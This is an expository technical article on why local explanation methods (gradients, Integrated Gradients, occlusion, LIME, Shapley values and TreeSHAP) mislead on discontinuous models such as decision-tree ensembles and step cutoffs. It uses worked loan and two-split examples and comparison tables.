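# Why local, smoothness-based explanations break on discrete and discontinuous model behavior

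## What gradient, perturbation and surrogate explanations assume

A local explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a lender's model refused an applicant or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a fireboat. Most methods produce an attribution, a list of scores meant to show how much each input feature contributed to the output. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Perturbation methods remove or replace parts of the input, and surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that imitates the real model near the input. These methods work well when the output changes gradually around the input, but many widely used models don't behave that way. A decision tree's output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, and a language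 model's input is made of words, with no intermediate values between them. How this affects an explanation depends on what the method assumes.

The model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d numbers, and returns one number f(x), such as a price or a probability. A local explanation is a claim about f near one x. For classifiers, *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around x paired with a simple function that is supposed to approximate f on that region. The explanation's error is the share of data points in the region on which f and the simple function disagree. Shrinking the region to the single point x can always bring this error to zero, but the explanation then gives only the model's output at x. The size of the region therefore matters, and gradient methods usually leave it unstated.

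### Five methods and their formulas

The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes by an infinitesimal amount:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the gradient of a class score to rank an image's pixels by their influence on that score, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The paper justifies this with the first-order Taylor estimate, f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·h, where f is the class score, x is the input and h is the change to the input. For a linear model, the estimate is exact and the gradient is the model's coefficients. For any other model, the user has to assume that the estimate holds over the whole change of interest, and the gradient does not show how far it holds.

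A gradient can also be 0 at x for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, compares x with a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between the two:

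IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients is usually used to divide the difference between a neural network's output f(x) and its baseline output f(x′) among the inputs. If f has a single input, with baseline 0 and value 2, and its slope is 1 on half of the line between them and 0 on the other half, the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full difference. The scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a footnote in the integrated gradients paper requires f to be continuous everywhere. Tree ensembles violate this condition, and exact path attribution for them has to account for the jumps separately.

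Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With baseline (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct for their own baselines. The user has to assume that the baseline is a sensible comparison and that the path from it to the input is appropriate, because the integral depends on the model's behavior at every point on that line, including points that resemble no real input.

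Occlusion drops derivatives altogether. It replaces feature i with a reference value, runs the model again and records the difference:

Oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and tracked the classifier's output to test whether the model was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. This assumes that an image with a grey square in it is a fair stand-in for the same image without the covered part. Occlusion also changes only one part of the input at a time, so if either of two features is enough for an approval, removing either one alone changes nothing and both score 0.

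Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, deal with that case by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that exclude i

The factorial term is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. When either of two features is enough, each now gets ½. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made these values a standard tool under the name SHAP, and analysts use them mostly to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S. To make the computation manageable, they offer the option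 of treating features as independent, which amounts to replacing the missing features with values from other records. This can create a record of a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment. Anyone who uses the scores has to assume that the model's outputs on such records are meaningful.

The surrogate method in widest use is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It switches off random subsets of the words in a text, or of the patches in an image, and runs the model on each altered input z. It then fits a linear function g to the results, giving more weight to inputs close to the original:

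minimize over g: Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is the string of 0s and 1s that records which parts are present, D is a distance, σ is the width of the sampling window, and Ω limits how many coefficients g may have. The coefficients of g are the attribution. LIME needs no access to a model's internals, so people use it to check classifiers that they can only query, and it can do this well. One classifier in the paper distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. LIME assumes that one linear model fits the whole window. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

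Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight methods, including the five above, all fit a linear function to the model. The methods differ in the neighborhood over which they fit it and in whether they match the model's values or its gradients. Unless the model is linear, an explanation that is accurate on one neighborhood is badly wrong on some other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave Shapley values out of their definition because they can find no region around x that corresponds to these values. The two papers disagree mostly about what "neighborhood" means. For Shapley values, Han and colleagues mean a set of on-and-off patterns, some of which replace nearly every feature, so the neighborhood is local only in a loose sense.

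### Tokens, embeddings, activations and logits

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed list. It first looks up each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, and its layers then transform these vectors. The numbers the network computes at an internal point for a given input are its activations at that point. At the end, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token on the list, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Gradients exist with respect to embeddings, activations and logits, which are continuous, but not with respect to tokens, which are discrete. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues propose the zero embedding as a baseline, a vector that need not correspond to any word, whereas LIME deletes whole words and does not operate on embeddings.

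### Continuity, differentiability and the Lipschitz bound

A function is continuous at x if its output stays as close as one likes to f(x) for all inputs close enough to x. It is differentiable at x if a linear function approximates it there with an error that shrinks faster than the distance to x. A Lipschitz bound is a cap K on steepness that holds everywhere:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂

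Neural networks normally pass the qualitative tests. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), most recent architectures use smooth activation functions (the formulas inside each artificial neuron) such as GELU and SiLU. Older image networks built on ReLU, the function max(0, x), are continuous and piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant inside each linear region and changes abruptly at the borders.

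The quantitative test is much harder to pass. Standard self-attention, which lets the tokens in a language model exchange information, has no global Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified it and trained language models of 145 million parameters with an enforced cap on the Lipschitz bound. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. They obtained that figure by combining the worst cases of all the components, and they note that the trained model operates far from it. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the network is that steep anywhere, but the bound is too loose to show that any particular gradient is reliable.

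Even a small K would not be enough. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has K = 1, and its gradient at x = 2 is still a bad guide to what happens below 1. The Taylor estimate also needs the gradient to change slowly. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error over a change of length h is at most βh²/2. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach the same condition from another direction. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the output. Gradients are informative about functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly. They are uninformative if all one knows is that the function is differentiable, because a tiny alteration around x can give such a function any gradient at x and leave it unchanged elsewhere.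 (For complete methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove limits of a different kind.)

### Three ways the assumption fails

At a true jump, the output changes by a fixed amount however small the step across it, so no Lipschitz bound exists. If the function is also piecewise constant (flat within regions, with jumps between them), the gradient is 0 almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that any explanation that tracks such a model closely must itself be unstable at the jump. It is hard to call this instability a flaw, because two applicants on either side of a cutoff get different decisions, and accurate explanations of those decisions should differ too.

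Some inputs have no intermediate values. Suppose a feature records whether an applicant owns a home, 0 for no and 1 for yes, and the model's output equals the feature. The formulas x, x² and x¹⁰ all match this model on both possible inputs, but their gradients at 1 are 1, 2 and 10. The gradient exists only once someone chooses how to extend the model to values between 0 and 1, and it depends on that choice. Tokens have the same problem, because their gradients depend on the embeddings used to represent them as continuous vectors.

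A steep change is continuous, and often differentiable, but so rapid that any practical step passes over it as if it were a jump. This case is the easiest to miss because the gradient exists and the software returns a number without a warning.

### A loan with a cutoff at 50

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) for incomes of 50 thousand or more and 0 (refuse) for incomes below that. An applicant earns 48 thousand. The gradient there is 0, so the Taylor estimate of the change in output from earning 4 thousand more is also 0. The actual change is 1, because the model outputs 1 at 52 thousand.

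The logistic curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 50))) replaces the jump with a smooth transition, where k sets the steepness. This function is infinitely differentiable, and its smallest Lipschitz constant is k/4.

| Model | Slope at 48 | Estimated gain, 48 to 52 | True gain | Smallest Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, k = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Logistic, k = 1 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
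| Logistic, k = 10 | 0.00000002 | 0.00000008 | almost 1 | 2.5 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

At k = 0.1 the gradient estimates the gain accurately. At k = 1 it misses nearly half of the gain, and at k = 10 it is as useless as it was for the step. Differentiability alone therefore does not make the method reliable. The error bound βh²/2 also becomes too loose to help, since at k = 10 it allows an error of about 77 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Smoothing the model by averaging it over random noise, a common remedy for kinks in ReLU networks, does not help much either. The smoothed function is infinitely differentiable, but the bound on how fast its gradient changes grows as the noise gets narrower, and wide noise gives the slope of a different model.

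The other methods also handle the cutoff poorly. A least-squares line fitted to the step model, using incomes spread evenly around 48, has a slope of 0 with a window of 1 on either side, 0.14 with a window of 4, and 0.07 with a window of 10, although the model is the same each time. Occlusion gives −1 if the reference income is 60 and 0 if it is 45. With income as the only feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's output minus the average output. If 70% of the reference applicants earn at least 50, the value is −0.7, and it would be the same for an income of 10. This accurately compares the applicant with the reference pool, but it doesn't show that the applicant is two thousand short of the cutoff.

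Integrated Gradients does somewhat better. For an approved applicant with an input of 52 and a baseline of 0, the integral on the step model is 0, although the outputs differ by 1. On the logistic curve with k = 10, the exact integral is 1, as completeness requires. But software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of gradient calls. With 20 evenly spaced points, almost all of them miss the narrow rise at 50, and the sum is about 0.02. With 300, it is 1.00. A user who compares the sum with the difference in outputs will notice the shortfall.

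Another way to avoid the problem is to explain the logit instead of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores for a different reason, which was that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For the logistic curve, the logit is k(x − 50), a straight line, so its gradient is exact over any distance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook treatment of LIME, notes that fitting a surrogate to logits makes the coefficients more remote from the model's final decision. In the loan example with k = 10, a raise from 48 to 49 adds 10 to the logit and less than 0.0001 to the probability of approval, while a raise from 49 to 50 adds another 10 to the logit and takes the probability to one half. Explaining the logit also helps only when the steep part is the last step of the model. If the cutoff is inside a tree or in an early layer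 of a network, the logit also changes steeply there.

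## Gradients and Integrated Gradients on tree ensembles

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, called splits. Each split compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input ends at a leaf, and the tree outputs the fixed number stored there, usually the average outcome of the training records that reached that leaf. The *Decision Trees* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a Python library, describes these predictions as "neither smooth nor continuous". The loan model with a cutoff at 50 is a tree with one split.

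One tree is seldom accurate enough, so practitioners combine many. A boosted ensemble adds up the leaf values of all its trees:

f(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_K(x)

Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that random forests have the same form and differ only in how they are trained. The "gradient" in "gradient boosting" is the gradient of the training error with respect to the prediction, which exists even though the prediction has no useful gradient with respect to the inputs.

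Each tree's output is constant between its split thresholds, so the sum of many trees is also constant between thresholds. An ensemble of 100 trees with seven splits each can have 700 thresholds, and its output may look like a smooth curve from a distance. Adding trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the gradient is still 0 between thresholds and undefined at them.

### What numerical integration returns

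Integrated Gradients returns 0 for every feature when it uses the exact gradient of a tree ensemble, as it did for the loan model with a cutoff. But tree libraries don't normally supply gradients, so users have to estimate each slope by running the model at two nearby points and dividing the difference in output by the distance between them.

Suppose the output jumps by 1 somewhere on a path of length 1. The software places 20 points on the path, 0.05 apart, and estimates the slope at each from a window 0.01 wide. If no window contains the jump, the total is 0. If one does, the estimated slope there is 1/0.01 = 100, which the software multiplies by the spacing of 0.05 to get a total of 5. A window contains the jump in one out of five grid placements, so the average over all placements is the correct value of 1, but any single grid gives either 0 or 5.

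*TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) measures these errors. On a single tree with five thresholds and a true change of 1.000, a grid of 5 points missed every jump and returned 0. Grids of 20 and 100 points both returned 1.155, and a grid of 1,000 points returned 1.008. The errors were much larger for a boosted ensemble that predicts log house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 292 columns of data. The errors below, for a sample of 100 houses, are multiples of the true difference between a house's prediction and the baseline prediction.

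| Points on the path | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 45.09 |
| 200 | 4.45 | 73.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 12.43 |

A total of 0 would produce an error of 1.00. An error of 4.45 means that the total was more than five times too large or had the wrong sign. PyPI's *TreeIG*, the page for Hentschel's software on the public index of Python packages, oversimplifies by describing numerical integration as recovering "approximately nothing". That is true of the exact gradient, but estimated slopes can also produce large numbers, which a user may mistake for a real attribution.

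### TreeIG, step by step

TreeIG replaces the numerical integral with an exact one. Take a single split at threshold c, where the output changes from a to b. Mathematicians have a generalized derivative for such functions:

f′(x) = (b − a) · δ(x − c)

Here δ is the Dirac impulse, which is 0 everywhere except at one point and has a total area of 1. As the logistic curve from the loan example gets steeper, its slope becomes a taller and narrower spike, but the area under the spike stays equal to the rise in output. The impulse is the limit of these spikes.

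The next step is to find where the path meets the split. The path is x(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. It crosses a threshold c on feature j at time

t* = (c − x′ⱼ) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

The crossing counts only if t* lies between 0 and 1 and the point on the path at t* follows the branches that lead to the split, because a split applies only to inputs that reach it.

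TreeIG then runs the model just before and just after the crossing and credits the whole difference, Δ, to feature j. This follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients. The impulse contributes Δ/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) to the integral for feature j, and the formula multiplies the integral by (xⱼ − x′ⱼ), which leaves Δ. The other features get nothing from this crossing, because the boundary is at right angles to the axis of feature j and the output does not vary along it. The attribution of a feature is the sum of its jumps:

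φⱼ = Σ Δ_q, summed over all crossings q of splits on feature j

The output is constant between crossings, so the jumps add up to f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires. For an ensemble, TreeIG attributes the jumps in each tree separately and adds the results. In the loan example, the path from a baseline income of 0 to an applicant's income of 52 crosses the cutoff of 50 at t* = 50/52 ≈ 0.96, and income gets the full credit of 1.

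Most of this was known before 2026. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, derived the same rule for a single crossing, as Hentschel acknowledges. They wanted to explain models that mix trees with neural networks, so their method integrates the gradient over the smooth stretches and adds the jumps separately. They also noticed a gap in the limit argument, because smooth functions can approach a step in many ways and some of these divide the credit differently. They used smooth approximations that stay constant along the boundary and proved that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies their axioms. One axiom gives no credit to a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input, and another requires the attribution to depend only on the model's behavior close to the path. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence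 of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, then gave a procedure for listing a tree's crossings in order. Hentschel mainly adds a shorter derivation for trees, public software and the numerical tests.

In those tests, the sum of jumps matched the difference in predictions for all 2,930 Ames houses, up to rounding. TreeIG was also far faster than the 1,000-point grid, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the speedup. The text gives a factor of roughly 2,700, but the reported run times of 0.0082 seconds for TreeIG and 2,764 seconds for the grid imply a factor of about 337,000. The grid run covered only 100 houses.

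In a more informative test, Hentschel used a smooth function of two features and calculated its exact Integrated Gradients by hand. With five one-split trees fitted to this function, TreeIG's attributions had correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 with the exact ones. With 200 trees of depth 4, both correlations were 0.99, and the average path crossed 140 boundaries. This is good evidence that TreeIG extends Integrated Gradients to trees rather than computing something different.

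The exact software needs numeric inputs without missing values, and for classifiers it explains the raw score, not the probability. For other piecewise constant models, Hentschel offers a version that needs no access to the trees. It runs the model at points along the path, finds the intervals where the output changes, and moves one feature at a time within each to see which caused the change. The total is correct on any grid because it is a sum of differences in output, but a coarse grid can put two crossings in one interval and divide the credit wrongly. Completeness is therefore a weak check on this version, and the PyPI page includes a warning about this.

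### Two splits and two similar inputs

Suppose a tree outputs 10 if x₁ exceeds 3 and x₂ exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. On the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (5, 3.4), x₂ reaches 2 at t = 2/3.4 ≈ 0.588, when x₁ is only 2.94, so the output stays at 0. Then x₁ reaches 3 at t = 3/5 = 0.6, and the output jumps to 10. TreeIG credits the whole jump to x₁. For the input (5, 3.3), x₂ reaches 2 at t ≈ 0.606, after x₁ has reached 3, so TreeIG credits the whole jump to x₂ instead.

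| Input | Time x₁ passes 3 | Time x₂ passes 2 | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3.4) | 0.600 | 0.588 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (5, 3.3) | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Hentschel discusses a tree of the same form and correctly says that, for the path, the credit belongs to the feature that crosses its threshold later. Both rows also satisfy completeness. But the explanation reverses completely between two inputs that differ by 0.1 in one feature and have the same output.

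The reversal happens along the line from the baseline through the corner (3, 2). Above that line x₁ gets everything, and below it x₂ does. The line runs through the middle of a region where the model is flat. The defense of unstable explanations at a loan cutoff doesn't work here, because the model treats the two inputs identically. (Proofs about how stable an explanation can be are a separate matter and apply to continuous models too.)

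Attributions can also change sharply between similar inputs when the model is continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), for which ordinary Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature. At (3, 3.1), x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 0, while at (3.1, 3) the scores are reversed. TreeIG inherits this behavior. The effect on a real model may be mild, because each jump in a large ensemble is usually small and reversing one pair of crossings moves only a little credit. Hentschel's tests do not settle this, because they measure completeness and accuracy but not how much attributions vary between similar inputs.

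### Baselines, paths and ties

With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the path to (5, 3.4) reaches x₁ = 3 at t = 0.5, before it reaches x₂ = 2, and all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so a user whose only criterion is a neutral output would have no reason to prefer either. With a baseline of (4, 3), where the output is already 10, both features get 0 credit.

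Averaging over many baselines makes the reversals less abrupt. With 100 baselines that all have an output of 0, each contributes at most 0.1 to a feature's average credit, so the credit changes in small steps unless many baselines switch at once. Ward and colleagues describe such averaging as normal practice, and Hentschel's software supports it. The attribution then reflects an average comparison with all the baselines, which is harder to explain to an applicant.

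The path matters as much as the baseline. When the features change one at a time, whichever changes second gets all 10. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 5, which is the Shapley value for this baseline at both (5, 3.4) and (5, 3.3). The straight-line path also depends on how each feature is encoded. If the second column holds x₂² instead of x₂ and the split becomes x₂² > 4, every prediction stays the same, but the path to (5, 3.3) crosses that split at t = 4/10.89 ≈ 0.37 instead of 0.606, and the credit moves from x₂ to x₁. Ward and colleagues show that averaging over one-feature-at-a-time paths avoids this problem.

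They still prefer the straight line when the application suggests no other path, because it usually stays closer to real data. They trained a tree ensemble on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, and both methods gave the two features about equal credit. After they retrained it with 200 extra points scattered over the wider area, the one-at-a-time average gave the first feature up to six times the credit of the second, while the straight-line attributions changed much less. This supports their view that one-at-a-time paths are more sensitive to regions with little data. It doesn't show that the straight line is more accurate, because the extra points followed the true pattern and the retrained model had changed away from the diagonal.

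If the path goes exactly through a corner, as it does for the input (5, 10/3), it crosses both boundaries at once. The integral then doesn't determine how to divide the jump between the features, so a convention is needed. Merrill and colleagues average over the orders in which the path could cross the boundaries if it went around the corner, which gives each feature 5 here. Hentschel mentions this rule along with simpler ones, such as equal division, and regards ties as too rare to matter much.

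That is reasonable for continuous measurements but not for yes-or-no features. scikit-learn normally places a threshold halfway between two observed values, which is 0.5 for a feature coded 0 or 1. If the baseline is an actual record, all the yes-or-no features that differ from the baseline cross their thresholds together, at exactly t = 0.5. Hentschel avoids most of these ties in the Ames test by using the average house as the baseline, but the order of the crossings then depends on how common each characteristic is.

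Any threshold between 0 and 1 on a yes-or-no feature gives the same predictions, so Hentschel also argues that the exact value is harmless. But the value can change which feature gets the credit. If an output of 10 requires two such features to be 1, and the baseline has both at 0, thresholds of 0.5 on the first feature and 0.9 on the second give all the credit to the second. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 give it all to the first.

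### Nearby inputs

TreeIG accounts exactly for the difference between two outputs, along one path. People often want an explanation for another purpose, which is to learn what would happen if the input changed a little. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, tries to recover a usable slope from the tree itself. For a split in a region of width w, the estimate is

slope ≈ 2(μ_R − μ_L) / w

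where μ_L and μ_R are the average outcomes to the left and right of the split. The factor of 2 is there because the centers of the two halves are about w/2 apart. Wycoff proves that the estimate approaches the true slope as the data and the number of splits grow, provided that the tree approximates a function with a continuous gradient. It describes that underlying function and not the tree, whose own slope is still 0. If the cutoff is real, the estimate misleads. For the loan model with incomes from 0 to 100, it gives a slope of 0.02 everywhere, and integrating this from 0 to 100 gives a change of 2, when the output changes by 1.

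For tree models, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends using a finite step instead of the derivative, because a large enough step will often cross a split. The result depends on the step size, but it accurately describes the model. In the two-split example, lowering x₁ from 5 to 4 does not change the output, but lowering it to 2.5 reduces the output by 10. Finite steps also show that a feature with a TreeIG credit of 0 can still affect the output. At (5, 3.4), x₁ has all the credit, yet lowering x₂ by only 1.4 reduces the output to 0, while x₁ would have to fall by 2 to have the same effect.

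## LIME and Shapley values on tree ensembles

LIME and Shapley values compare the model's outputs at inputs some distance apart, so a flat region around the input does not make their scores 0 as it does the gradient. The scores depend on which inputs the method compares.

### A line fitted to a step

Take the applicant who earns 48 thousand and the model that approves at 50. Let u be the difference between a sampled income and 48, spread evenly from −h to h, with equal weight for every sample. The least-squares slope is the covariance of u with the output, divided by the variance of u, which is h²/3. If h is 2 or less, the samples do not extend past the cutoff and the slope is 0. If h is larger, the output is 1 for u between 2 and h, and the covariance is

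(1/2h) · ∫₂ʰ u du = (h² − 4)/(4h)

which gives

slope = 3(h² − 4)/(4h³)

| h | Slope | Share of the output's variation that the line captures | Income at which the line reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.139 | 42% | 50.4 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 72% | 49.4 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 75% | 49.3 |

The slope peaks at 0.144 when h is about 3.5 and then falls. For wide windows it is close to 3/(4h), which does not depend on the applicant's distance from the cutoff. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested checking how well the line fits, but that would not help here because the fit is best in the widest window. LIME's distance weights soften the edges of the window, but someone still has to choose its width.

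For any h of 3 or more, the line reaches one half within 0.7 thousand of the true cutoff, so it does locate the cutoff approximately. But finding that point requires the intercept, and LIME's users normally look only at the coefficients.

### How tabular LIME works by default

The standard LIME software for tables of numbers fits something else unless the user changes the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what it computes. The software first divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make an altered input, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin. It then records only whether each feature landed in the applicant's own bin (1) or in another (0), and it fits the linear model to these 0s and 1s. If m of the d features landed in other bins, the altered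 input gets the weight

π = exp(−m / (2ν²)), with ν² = 0.75d by default

An altered input that shares no bin with the applicant has m = d and a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, however many features there are. Default tabular LIME is therefore only weakly local. When ν is large, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficient of feature j reduces to a simple difference:

βⱼ = (average output with feature j in the applicant's bin) − (average output with feature j in another bin)

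With a single feature this holds for any ν. In the loan example, suppose one bin runs from 45 to 60 thousand and two thirds of the values drawn there are above 50 thousand. The average output is 2/3 in that bin and 1/3 across the other three, since the model refuses everyone in the two lower bins and approves everyone in the top one. The coefficient is the difference, +1/3, so an applicant with 48 thousand gets a positive score for income even though the model refuses them. An applicant with 52 thousand gets the same score, although the model approves them. At 44.9 thousand, in the next bin down, the score drops to −0.56, although the model refuses applicants just above and just below 45 thousand.

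The method does much better on linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each of its coefficients is proportional to the model's own coefficient λⱼ, and that a feature the model does not use gets 0, which also holds for other models. The factor multiplying λⱼ is the mean of feature j in the applicant's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. If the feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the applicant's value is 1, the factor is 3.33 with four bins and 0 with five, because the value then falls in the middle bin. In their experiment with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to 0. A score of 0 for an average value is defensible, and Shapley values give the same answer for a linear model, but a score that depends on the number of bins is harder to defend.

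LIME can mislead on trees because its weights count the features whose bins differ from the input's and ignore how far apart those bins are. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if two features are both in their top quartile, and 0 otherwise. Under the default settings, an input in that corner gets a score of 0.32 for each feature. An input with the first feature in the top quartile and the second in the bottom quartile still gets 0.23 for the first, although the output is 0 there and in all the adjoining bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern with a tree fitted to a single bump, where inputs far from the bump still got a high score for the feature they shared with it. They expect such alignments to be rarer when there are many features. The 0.23 is valid as a global result, since a high first feature raises the output on average over the whole dataset, but users of a local method are likely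 to misread it.

### How TreeSHAP computes Shapley values

The Shapley formula contains only differences between values of v(S), the model's expected output when the features in S are known. It has no derivatives, so it still applies when the model's output jumps. Computing it directly is hard because there are over a billion sets for 30 features. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed for tree ensembles, avoids listing them.

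The algorithm handles each tree separately and adds the results, which is legitimate because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values. Within a tree, it considers one leaf at a time. The leaf's contribution to v(S) is its stored value multiplied by one factor for each split on the way to it:

- If S contains the split's feature, the factor is 1 when the applicant's value leads toward the leaf and 0 when it leads away.
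- If S does not contain it, the factor is the fraction of training records at that split that went toward the leaf.

The weight of a set in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP needs only the total of these products for each set size. It can update these totals feature by feature as it moves down the tree. The running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth.

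This is the path-dependent form of TreeSHAP. The interventional form estimates marginal Shapley values, which fill in missing features from a set of background records. Its running time grows with the number of records, and the software's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* introduces a newer algorithm, Woodelf, that computes the interventional form in linear time.

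### Two trees that compute the same function

The two forms can disagree about which feature mattered most. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give an example with two features. The output is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, the output is 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. Two different trees produce these same outputs for every input. One tests x₂ first, and tests x₁ only when x₂ is positive. The other tests x₁ first and then x₂ on both sides.

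In the data, both features are negative in 33% of records and both are positive in 39%. In 27%, x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, and in the remaining 1%, x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. The average output is 1.74. An input with negative x₁ and positive x₂ has an output of 1, so its scores must add up to 1 − 1.74 = −0.74.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
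| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The difference comes from the fractions at the splits. Suppose x₁ is known to be negative and x₂ is unknown. The tree that tests x₂ first uses the share of all records with positive x₂ (66%). The tree that tests x₁ first uses the share with positive x₂ among records with negative x₁ (45%). Marginal Shapley values use only the model's outputs and the background records, so they are the same for two trees that compute the same function.

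Filom and colleagues worked at Discover Financial Services. US law requires lenders like Discover to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent scores, the main factor for 27% of the inputs in this example depends on the order of the tests. The two trees are also nearly equal on the usual criteria for choosing splits, so a small change in the training data could determine which one a lender gets.

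The main argument for the path-dependent form is that marginal values rely on unrealistic records. Here they give weight to the combination of positive x₁ and negative x₂, which almost never occurs. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses the path-dependent form for this reason, as a convenient approximation to the expected output given the known features. Filom and colleagues show that this approximation can fail to converge to that expectation even with unlimited data. The true conditional expectation would avoid the unrealistic records, but it is hard to estimate and can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. The marginal form seems safer for explaining what a particular model did.

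### Constant within a cell

Extending every threshold in a tree across the whole input space divides that space into a grid of rectangular cells. Filom and colleagues prove that both forms of TreeSHAP give constant scores inside each cell. Moving an input within its cell does not change the result of any test in the tree, whichever features are missing, so every v(S) stays the same.

The tree from the earlier example outputs 10 if x₁ exceeds 3 and x₂ exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the background records pass each test, and that passing one is independent of passing the other.

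| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Above 2 | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Up to 3 | Above 2 | 0 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| Above 3 | Up to 2 | 0 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| Up to 3 | Up to 2 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

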